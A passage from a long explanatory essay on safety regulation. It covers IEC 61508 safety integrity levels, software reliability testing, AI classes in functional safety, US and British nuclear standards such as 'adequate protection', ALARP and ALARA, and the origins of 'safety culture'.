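The company then considers a protective device with 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures per hour. Like the hidden failures in the FAA's rules, such a failure goes unnoticed until the next test. The probability that the device has already failed is close to zero just after a test and rises steadily until the next one, when it reaches the failure rate multiplied by the interval between tests. On average it is half that. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours, the average is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 1.97 × 10⁻³, so the device just passes.

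| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Meets the 2 × 10⁻³ target? | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.99 × 10⁻³ | Yes | SIL 3 |
| 1 year | 1.97 × 10⁻³ | Yes, just | SIL 2 |
| 2 years | 3.94 × 10⁻³ | No | SIL 2 |

With a test every two years, the device stays in the SIL 2 band but allows almost twice the tolerable accident rate. A buyer who writes only "SIL 2" in the contract, without the 2 × 10⁻³, therefore omits part of the requirement. The band also depends as much on the maintenance schedule as on the device.

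The calculation assumes that each test finds every hidden failure and that the control and protection systems fail independently, which may not be true if they share a power supply. A calculated result within a level's band is also not enough to claim that level. For SIL 3 and 4, the 1995 draft accepted a theoretical prediction only if the components already had a long record in similar systems and conditions, with relevant failure data.

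### What the SIL requires of software

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ comes from data on component failures and doesn't account for mistakes in any program the device runs. To address those mistakes, the standard has developers use the SIL to choose methods from tables, with more demanding methods at higher levels. Brazendale reproduced this extract from the 1995 draft.

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
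|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) | No entry | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Semi-formal methods | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Structured methodology | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Modular approach | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
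| Design and coding standards | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

These are process requirements, and an auditor can check them fairly well. For example, documents should show whether the team wrote a formal specification. The third edition also adds minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess a system, which strengthens the last of the five steps.

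An audit result can mislead when a company turns it back into a failure rate. The IEC accepts in the 2025 draft that nobody can, in general, put a probability on systematic failures, but it still lets a company consider the numerical target "achieved if all the requirements in this document have been met". A claim of SIL 3 for a program therefore looks like a measurement of its failure rate, even though most of the evidence is about how people wrote the program.

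### Whether the methods deliver the failure rates

Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, cites the engineers Hamilton and Rees on a mistake companies can make with these levels. A company that needs a SIL 3 system follows the process for SIL 3 and concludes that it has built one. It can properly conclude only that it followed good practice and collected the matching evidence. Redmill, a safety consultant, thought that this evidence usually increased confidence in the software but did not show that the software met its target.

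Redmill also objected that suppliers had begun to advertise products such as "a SIL 3 pump". A SIL belongs to a safety function in a particular setting, and a pump may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. A SIL also leaves out qualities that may matter more than the failure rate. In one air traffic control failure, a brief loss of power crashed a system that then took about an hour to restart. A target for failures per hour would not have covered the length of the outage, which was a large part of the problem.

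The label could also mean different things in different standards. British car-software guidelines from 1994 based the level on how well the people in a car could still control it after a failure. The guidelines described the acceptable failure rate at the top level as "extremely improbable", the FAA's phrase, but gave no number because nobody could measure such low rates for software with confidence. A British defence standard based its levels on the severity of the accident and, for backup functions, on how likely the first function was to fail. It let designers build a SIL 4 function from two independent SIL 3 components under strict conditions. Someone had told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508, but that standard has no such rule.

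Bishop, a software reliability researcher, went further and argued that there was "no technical basis" for linking the recommended methods to the failure rates. One reason is that larger programs contain more faults. Good commercial practice might leave three faults per thousand lines of code, so the same methods would leave three faults in a program of 1,000 lines and 3,000 in one of a million. The two programs would probably not have the same failure rate just because their developers followed the same table.

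Bishop tested the link on data from a safety-related system with 200,000 lines of new code, whose developers had used a SIL 1 process. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began.

Bishop used a worst-case formula to turn the number of remaining faults into a failure rate. A fault that causes failures often will probably have appeared during testing, and one that causes them very rarely adds little risk, so the worst fault lies in between. If developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, after *T* hours of testing each remaining fault adds at most 1/(*eT*) to the failure rate, where *e* is about 2.718. The final test lasted 1,060 hours. With one dangerous fault left, the predicted time between dangerous failures was at least 2.718 × 1,060, or about 2,880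 hours. With two, the minimum was about 1,440 hours.

SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, 35 to 70 times longer than the worst-case prediction for the equipment. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the prediction was probably pessimistic, as a worst-case figure should be. A more generous assumption, which Bishop called unjustified, raised the predicted time between dangerous failures to only about 14,000 hours. The system still met its own safety requirements because other protections limited the harm from a failure.

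This is only one project, although Bishop considered its data fairly typical, but it is enough to refute the idea that following the SIL 1 methods guarantees the target rate. The methods may still produce SIL 1 software in some cases, and Bishop calculated that the same process could meet the target for a program of 10,000 lines. Six years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the methods proved. They had also seen little hard evidence on how well the methods worked, because few people collected it.

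The usual defence of a SIL is that it is a target and a guide to how much care a system deserves. Redmill accepted this defence, and it is a strong one, because a company has limited time and money and it makes sense to require more rigorous work where a failure would kill more people. Littlewood and Strigini also called it reasonable in principle to require stricter methods for more critical software. But this defence justifies using a SIL to instruct developers before they start, not treating the target as achieved once they have finished, which the 2025 draft still permits.

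Bishop proposed separate terms for the level a safety function requires and the grade of its software. IEC has since moved some way towards this by using "systematic capability" for how well an element guards against systematic failure, and the third edition clarifies how that differs from the SIL the function requires. Bishop also wanted to define the software grade by the number of dangerous faults likely to remain. After 10,000 hours of testing, SIL 1 would require at least a 73% chance that no dangerous faults remained, and SIL 4 at least a 99.97% chance. Developers can relate their methods to faults more directly than to failures per hour, but they would still need data on how many faults each method removes.

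### How long a test would have to run

Testing a finished program can rarely show that it meets the strictest targets, so a company usually can't rely on testing to avoid the argument about methods. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) explain why.

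A program is either right or wrong for a given input, but it can still have a failure rate. Inputs arrive unpredictably in use, and the ones that expose a mistake turn up at some average rate. If this rate, λ, stays constant, the probability of running for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*).

Now suppose the program has run for *T* hours and nothing has gone wrong. If its true failure rate were λ or worse, the chance of such a clean run would have been e^(−λ*T*) at most. To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is better than λ, the tester needs that chance to be no greater than 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *T* gives:

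*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must run for 3/λ hours without a failure. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years. For a function that acts only on demand, a similar calculation gives about 3/*p* consecutive demands without a failure, where *p* is the probability of failure on demand. The table uses the least strict figure in each SIL band.

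| SIL | Failure-free hours needed | The same in years, for one unit | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 | 300 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 | 30,000 |

Bishop's 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure give 95% confidence only that the rate is below one such failure per 1,000 hours. Showing SIL 1 with the same confidence would take 100 times as long.

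Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy would wait on average more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and budgets for this kind of system rarely cover more than ten copies.

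Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system at successive points in testing. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, so the tester needs another long run without failures to be confident in the repaired program.

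Functions that act only on demand are much easier to test. If staging a realistic demand takes ten minutes, 3,000 demands take 500 hours, which a large plant can afford for a SIL 3 function. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people had credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

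Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical, but the simulated inputs may not resemble real ones, or the program that checks the results may be wrong. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, although another part of the standard states that it is very difficult to show very high reliability this way.

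Even though nobody can prove 10⁻⁹, whoever approves a system should know if the evidence supports only limited confidence in it, since they may prefer a simpler design or a second layer of protection. The result therefore doesn't support engineers who conclude that numbers for software are a waste of effort, or those who, as Littlewood and Strigini noted, use it to defend certification by methods alone. Strigini (2025) was still warning, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong".

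### AI inside a safety function

Machine learning makes the methods route harder as well. IEC 61508's software methods depend on people writing down what a program should do, building it and checking the result against what they wrote. A learned model gets much of its behaviour from data, so part of the specification may never exist. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, lists this among the main obstacles to verification. If a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour also drifts from what its developers tested. Mature safety standards did not cover AI when the report came out, and some explicitly banned it.

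TR 5469 offers information and contains no requirements. It sorts AI first by how it is used.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but with no automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
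| B2 | A development tool only, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated well enough to have no effect on it |

It then sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing methods apply. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and Class III is technology that neither approach covers. A small model that reproduces a well-understood physical relationship is much easier to justify than one whose developers cannot scientifically explain what it has learned.

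The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 uses these classes to set its scope. It covers Class I software in the ordinary way, and Class II only in combination with extra requirements in another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it says only that companies can apply SILs to the hardware that runs the software. This implies that a Class III model cannot receive its own SIL, though a company could still add a conventional safety function outside the model. In the tank example, an AI system might control the filling while a simple level switch, with its own SIL, cuts off the pump.

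TS 22440 is unfinished. It will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes it as a companion to existing functional safety standards. The examples were still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026. If the final text of IEC 61508 keeps its reference to TS 22440 and comes out first, companies with Class II software will have to follow unfinished requirements.

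IEC 61508 gives even less guidance on the person who watches the machine. IEC's 2004 guide includes "any critical actions of a human operator" in a safety-related system, and the 2025 draft also allows a person to be part of one. But the draft does not cover human factors in detail, and its new requirements on them apply only to hazard and risk analysis. A company that relies on an operator to stop an AI-controlled machine can therefore calculate a failure rate for the stop button and its wiring, but the standard has no comparable method for estimating how likely the operator is to press the button in time.

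## How nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain filled open legal terms

Before an engineer can choose a safety integrity level, someone has to decide how often an accident can be tolerated, and IEC 61508 leaves that decision to others. Legislators did the same for nuclear power. The US Congress required reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public, and the British Parliament required employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", but neither defined its phrase. American regulators wrote detailed rules for reactor designs to specify what adequate protection requires. British regulators kept the general duty on operators and published numbers to show roughly what it requires.

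### "Adequate protection" and the single-failure criterion

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of both promoting and regulating the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, Congress left the AEC to use its technical expertise to decide what "adequate protection" meant in practice. Both agencies have treated the phrase as equivalent to "no undue risk", which is just as open to interpretation.

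*No Undue Risk*, another NRC history, explains that the AEC began with few firm criteria because it did not want to stifle a young industry. The AEC also had little operating data. Engineers therefore picked the most dangerous accident that seemed credible, usually a sudden break in a large coolant pipe, assumed pessimistic consequences and checked whether the design could cope. They did not calculate how likely the accident was, so they did not have to say how much risk remained.

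The AEC could also postpone its definitive safety finding for an individual plant. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), unions argued before the Supreme Court that the AEC had to find a reactor safe before letting a company build it. The Court held that "reasonable assurance" was enough for a construction permit, and that the definitive finding could wait until the company applied to operate the plant.

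In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued its General Design Criteria, a set of engineering principles for all commercial reactors. Many of them rely on the single-failure criterion. A single failure is an event that stops a component from performing its safety function, together with any further failures that the event causes. A safety system meets the criterion if it can still do its job after any single failure. Two pumps that can each cool the reactor alone would meet it, but not if both draw power from one switchboard, because a switchboard failure would stop both pumps.

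A reviewer can use drawings to check whether a design meets the single-failure criterion, without knowing failure rates, as with the FAA's rule against single catastrophic failures. But because the criterion ignores failure rates, it treats a pump that fails every month like one that fails once a century, and it does not require a system to survive two independent failures, however likely they are.

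It was also unfinished. The AEC distinguished active components, such as pumps, from passive ones, such as pipes. The conditions for assuming that a passive part of a fluid system fails were "under development", according to a footnote that was still in the regulations half a century later. The AEC had been open about such gaps. The D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court in Washington, quoted the agency's statement that "some of the definitions need further amplification".

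### Numbers for emergency cooling

If a reactor loses its coolant, an emergency system has to flood the core with water before the fuel overheats. Around 1970, some tests and computer models at AEC laboratories indicated that these systems might not always work, and experts disputed the results. The AEC issued interim criteria in 1971. It opened a rulemaking on 30 November of that year to decide whether to keep them (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

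The hearings were bitter. Critics said that the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power had interfered with its safety research, and press reports alleged that it had harassed employees who wanted stricter standards. The staff lacked much of the research they needed to support their criteria. The AEC nevertheless settled on five, at the end of 1973, for the period after a loss of coolant:

- the fuel cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), against 2,300 °F in the interim criteria
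- oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point
- the reaction between cladding and steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted
- the core keeps a shape that water can cool
- the system can go on removing heat for as long as necessary.

The first two limits concern brittleness. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, and heavily oxidised cladding can shatter when cold water reaches it. Companies cannot break the main pipe of a working power station as a test, so they show compliance by calculation. The AEC therefore specified the calculation method as well as the limits. For example, engineers had to assume 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard estimate of the time. Two competent assessors could then expect to reach the same verdict on the same design, which they could not expect with "adequate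 protection" alone.

The criteria led some reactor designers to make significant changes to their fuel, and one utility closed an older plant rather than pay for the modifications. In the late 1970s and 1980s, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small reactor built for the purpose, which gave the calculations some of the support they had lacked.

Later research found that cladding absorbs hydrogen during long use, which makes it brittle at lower levels of oxidation than the AEC had assumed. Fuel could therefore meet the 17% limit and still be at risk of shattering. The NRC proposed a revised rule in 2014. The AEC had also written the original rule for particular zirconium alloys, so companies that developed better ones had to ask for exemptions. The rule was easy to verify, but changes in fuel gradually made it a poorer guide to safety, as often happens with precise criteria.

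### From worst cases to probabilities

E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* describes NRC historian Thomas Wellock's account of a long argument over two approaches to reactor safety. The older approach, defence in depth, is to put several layers of protection between an imagined accident and the public. The newer one is to calculate how likely accidents are. The NRC published the first full calculation for American reactors, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975.

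The study found that a large release of radiation was very unlikely, and that smaller leaks, natural disasters and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break the AEC had focused on. Critics replied that the data were too thin to give a true probability and that the study had missed plausible accidents. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its support from the study's executive summary, which compared nuclear risks with others, but continued to endorse the main report. That March, a small leak and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had not predicted the exact sequence, but it had identified both causes as important.

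Official inquiries into the accident told the NRC to explain what it was aiming for. After a trial period, the NRC adopted two safety goals in 1986. The first is that nuclear plants should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals. The second is that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

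- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

At the time, an American's yearly risk of dying was about 5 in 10,000 from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer. The objectives were 0.1% of these risks, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The 0.1% is a judgement about what counts as "significant", and the NRC said that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Because the objectives are ratios, the permitted risk from a reactor would, oddly, fall if roads became safer.

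Engineers find these objectives hard to use because whether a plant meets them depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. The NRC wanted a simpler target for the plant itself, and suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. It had not yet defined a large release. In 1989 its staff proposed counting any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. The commissioners then asked for a definition that did not depend on the site. In 1993 the staff found that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million target, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the NRC gave up trying to define the term.

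It used two other figures instead. Severe damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years, and if it does, the containment building around the reactor should have no more than a one-in-ten chance of failing. Together these give 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ a year for a release, ten times the abandoned target. In 1998 the NRC used the same 10⁻⁵ in guidance on changes to existing plants, as the benchmark for a large *early* release, one that happens before people nearby can get away. The connection with the first health objective is simple:

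10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

A plant at the benchmark therefore meets the objective for prompt deaths if such a release would give an average person within a mile at most a 5% chance of dying.

According to the NRC history, the agency also never set a target for how well people operate a plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, wanted one as a third objective because the calculations mostly covered plant design. The committee called this objective essential but had no measure for it. In 1990 the commissioners agreed that good operation was vital to safety but said that nobody could quantify it in the same way as the other objectives.

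### Why the NRC still has no definition

None of these figures defines "adequate protection". The NRC decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were too large for the figures to be used as licensing standards, and about a decade later it told its staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "'goals' and not limits". It also said that adequate protection is a "case by case finding" and that a general definition was unnecessary.

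The NRC presumes that a plant complying with its regulations is adequately protected, unless new information reveals an unexpected hazard. The advisory committee suggested that inspectors check each plant against the regulations, and that the NRC check the regulations against the safety goals by looking at the risk from all plants built under them. Inspectors would then never need to decide what "adequate" means, but the NRC would still have to judge whether the regulations together provided enough protection.

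The lack of a definition mattered most when the NRC wanted to order improvements at plants it had already licensed, a process known as backfitting. The Humboldt Bay plant in California received 64 such orders in the 14 years to 1976. Companies complained about the expense, while others thought the agency was ignoring the need to improve outdated plants. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that it would normally order a backfit only if the change would substantially increase safety and the benefit justified the cost.

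The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the law did not allow the NRC to consider cost at all. The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) gave neither side everything it wanted. The court found two levels in the Act:

| | Adequate protection | Protection beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Must the NRC require it? | Yes | No, but it may |
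| May cost affect what the NRC requires? | No | Yes, including by strict cost-benefit analysis |
| May a company plead that it cannot afford it? | No | The NRC may take this into account |

The NRC accepted that a company could not escape an existing standard because of cost, but it wanted to weigh costs when it set a new one. The court rejected this. Because "adequate protection" was "not a self-defining concept", the NRC had to define it, and weighing costs at that stage would let them indirectly affect how much protection was required. The judges threw out the whole rule and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose.

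A level of safety set without regard to cost works only if people can tell where it ends. In 1988 the NRC rewrote the rule to say that it would ignore cost when defining, redefining or enforcing adequate protection, but it still did not say what adequate protection was. The campaigners went back to court and asked for "objective criteria" to separate adequate protection from safety improvements beyond it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule without such criteria in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), though it left people free to challenge how the NRC applied the rule. The NRC can therefore still decide for each improvement whether cost is relevant, and an outsider who suspects that cost influenced that decision has no published threshold to check it against.

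The second level also has an open term, since a backfit has to bring a "substantial" increase in safety. The NRC explained that substantial means "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree", but this definition gives little guidance. Under the NRC's more useful screening guidance, reducing the frequency of core damage by 10⁻⁴ a year or more clearly counts as substantial.

### Britain's "reasonably practicable"

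The British phrase comes from older safety laws, including those for coal mines. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. The law required the roadway to be secure unless that was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board argued that it could not be expected to prop up every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal ruled for the miner's widow because the case concerned the risk on that road, and the Board had not shown that dealing with it would cost too much.

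Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. The owner must make this comparison before an accident happens.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the phrase "reasonably practicable" to employers generally, including nuclear operators, and covered risks to the public as well as to workers. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Regulators often express the duty as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

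Asquith's test leaves open how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and whether some risks are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. Both questions came up between 1983 and 1985, when Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on the risks people should have to tolerate from nuclear power. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992).

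HSE chose the word "tolerable" over "acceptable". Tolerability meant "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", while expecting someone to keep it under control. The document divides individual risk of death into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable whatever the benefit, except in extraordinary circumstances. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually ask for further reductions. In the middle band, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

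| Person at risk | Intolerable above, per year | Broadly acceptable below, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Member of the public, any large industrial plant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Member of the public, new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 (a benchmark) | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The one-in-a-million figure is close to the American health objectives, but regulators use them differently. An American plant does not have to meet the objectives to get a licence, whereas a British operator whose risk falls between the two lines has to justify every reasonable improvement it decides not to make, even if the risk is already well below the upper limit.

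Inspectors usually begin by comparing a plant with relevant good practice, meaning the standards and methods the regulator recognises for that kind of hazard, rather than with probabilities. They expect the operator to match good practice or do as well by other means. Calculations matter more where good practice is unclear or a new design goes beyond it.

### A cost-and-risk example

Suppose an accident at a plant has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill five members of the public. A new valve would prevent 80% of these accidents over the plant's remaining 40 years. The expected number of deaths it would prevent is:

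10⁻⁴ × 5 × 0.8 × 40 = 0.016

British government departments value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is about £32,000. The operator then has to multiply this by a factor for gross disproportion. HSE has never fixed this factor, but in evidence to the Sizewell inquiry it suggested up to three for workers, two for members of the public at low risk and ten for members of the public at high risk.

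| Cost of the valve | Factor of 2 (limit £64,000) | Factor of 10 (limit £320,000) |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | Fit it | Fit it |
| £200,000 | Grossly disproportionate | Fit it |
| £1 million | Grossly disproportionate | Grossly disproportionate |

The arithmetic is enough to reach a verdict in the first and last rows. For the £200,000 valve, the verdict depends on whether the risk counts as high, so two careful assessors could disagree. The example leaves out injuries, evacuation and contaminated land, which could easily outweigh the deaths in a real nuclear accident.

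In the United States, the NRC would first decide whether adequate protection requires the same valve. If it does, the operator must fit it whatever the cost. If not, the NRC would compare cost and benefit without a disproportion factor, but with a higher value for a life, about $9 million in its guidance. The benefit would be about $144,000. The American calculation is more predictable once it starts, but whether the NRC will do it at all is less predictable.

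### The case for leaving a term open

An EU directive of 1989 made employers responsible for safety "in every aspect related to the work", with a narrow exception for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The European Commission argued that the British phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers escape this responsibility by pointing to cost. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007. It found that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording failed to meet the directive's requirements. The ruling established that an open term could satisfy European safety law, though the court did not endorse the British approach as the best one.

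The main argument for an open term is that it keeps up with knowledge. A British operator cannot settle for a safety measure from 1990 if a better one has become cheap, even if no regulator has updated a rule. The cladding limits could be updated only through a new rulemaking. An open term also keeps the operator, who knows the plant best, responsible for identifying hazards. If a regulator lists everything that an operator must do, the operator may reasonably treat the list as complete, leaving nobody responsible for hazards the regulator missed.

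This argument is much weaker where the operator lacks the expertise to do the analysis or the regulator cannot tell a good justification from a bad one. The British approach deals with part of the problem by making the operator prove its case. The American courts let the NRC keep its term open without explaining in advance where the boundary lies.

Open terms can also lead to unequal or lax treatment. In the 1970s, the NRC found that its inspectors usually agreed about large problems at a plant but differed significantly on specifics. Companies later complained that its performance reviews varied by region. Congress's auditors concluded that the NRC's failure to define safety precisely had led to subjective judgements and let some problem plants stay off the list for closer supervision. In 1999 the NRC adopted a new inspection system with more objective measures, and a 2006 audit found that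 it had improved oversight, though safety culture remained a weak point.

Open terms also cost money, because a company that cannot predict what an inspector will accept may do more than necessary or have to make changes after construction has started. These costs are a good reason to set precise rules for recurring decisions, such as how hot cladding may get, but a weaker reason to define the overall duty, which matters most for hazards nobody has foreseen. The failed definition of "large release" also shows that a precise target can create a different policy from the one intended if nobody checks it against its purpose.

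### The American attempt to remove "reasonably achievable"

The United States has been testing these arguments on another phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Since 1971, its radiation rules have required exposures to meet this standard as well as fixed dose limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) explains that the limits set the maximum dose and ALARA kept doses as far below it as practical. A worker's limit is 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year, so a plant that exposed its staff to 4 rem a year for no good reason would comply with the limit but violate ALARA.

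In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reform of the NRC, which directed the agency to reconsider ALARA and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". The Energy Department dropped ALARA for its own facilities in January 2026, and on 1 July the NRC proposed dropping it for everyone it regulates. "We're just removing the ambiguity," its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters.

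Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes what would replace ALARA. The proposed rule would tie precautions to dose thresholds. In the NRC's example, an expected dose of 100 millirem a year might require radiation training, and 500 millirem, a tenth of the worker's limit, might require individual monitoring. Below the limit, a company could use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to prevent a dose or allow it. An inspector would mainly verify that doses stayed within the limit, which the NRC calls a "go/no-go" approach.

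The NRC complains that people have read ALARA as an instruction to reduce doses "without a reasonable stopping point". Amir Bahadori, a radiation safety expert at Kansas State University, agrees that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. But when the NRC rejected earlier petitions to abolish ALARA, it said that compliance depended on whether a company had taken reasonable measures to track and reduce exposures, not on whether doses were at an absolute minimum. The NRC says it still holds that view, so it could have tried publishing clearer criteria for "reasonable measures" before removing the duty.

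Removal is harder to defend because the NRC is keeping the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose carries some cancer risk and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. On that model, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out, no level of exposure is safe. A dose just under the limit is almost as harmful as one just over it, so reducing it further still lowers the risk. The NRC expects industry practice to keep doses down anyway. That may well happen at existing plants, which can keep their current programmes, but it is less certain at new companies under pressure to cut costs.

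The proposal also loosens some numerical limits. The annual limit for workers stays at 5 rem, but a worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if their five-year average stayed below 5. The level for radioactive releases into the environment would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The NRC estimates that this would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 cases per 100 people. Companies whose releases exceeded the new level would have to consider "cost-justified" corrective actions, and if none were justified, they could propose a higher level for themselves, below 100 millirem. Nicole Martinez, a radiation safety expert at Clemson University, doubts that this removes subjectivity and suspects that some of the changes are "just a different type of subjectivity".

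The change is expected to save the industry, the states and the NRC a total of about $10.5 million a year, which Bahadori calls small next to operating costs. The savings could disappear if workers asked for higher pay because they felt less safe. The better argument for the change is that designers of new reactors would know sooner what they have to build. The American Institute of Physics reported that a final rule was due in November 2026, but the NRC had not announced one by late that month.

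The term "adequate protection" remains in the Act, which an executive order cannot change. The reforms have changed how companies can show that they provide it. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes a rule that the NRC finalised in October and that takes effect 30 days after official publication. It lets companies applying to build commercial reactors use test data from Energy Department and military demonstration projects. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

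Britain has been reconsidering "reasonably practicable" for similar reasons. In November 2025, a government taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, published its *Nuclear Regulatory Review* with 47 recommendations. The review found that regulators and operators had become too averse to risk and spent heavily on changes that did little for safety. Within days the government accepted all the recommendations in principle, and it aimed to carry them out within two years. The review mainly criticised how people applied the duty, since Asquith's test already allows an operator to refuse a grossly disproportionate expense. An operator that fears a long argument with its regulator may still find it cheaper to make the change.

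## How auditors have dealt with "safety culture"

The NRC's advisers wanted a target for how well people operate a plant, but the commissioners said nobody could quantify it. Much of what the advisers had in mind is called "safety culture", the attitudes and habits that determine whether staff put safety first. No instrument measures an attitude directly, so an auditor must infer it from a proxy, such as what people do, what they write down or how they answer a survey. But the proxy may no longer reflect the attitude once people know that someone is checking the proxy.

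### From Chernobyl to a list of questions

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The industry soon used the term widely but had little guidance on how to assess safety culture. INSAG tried to provide some in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

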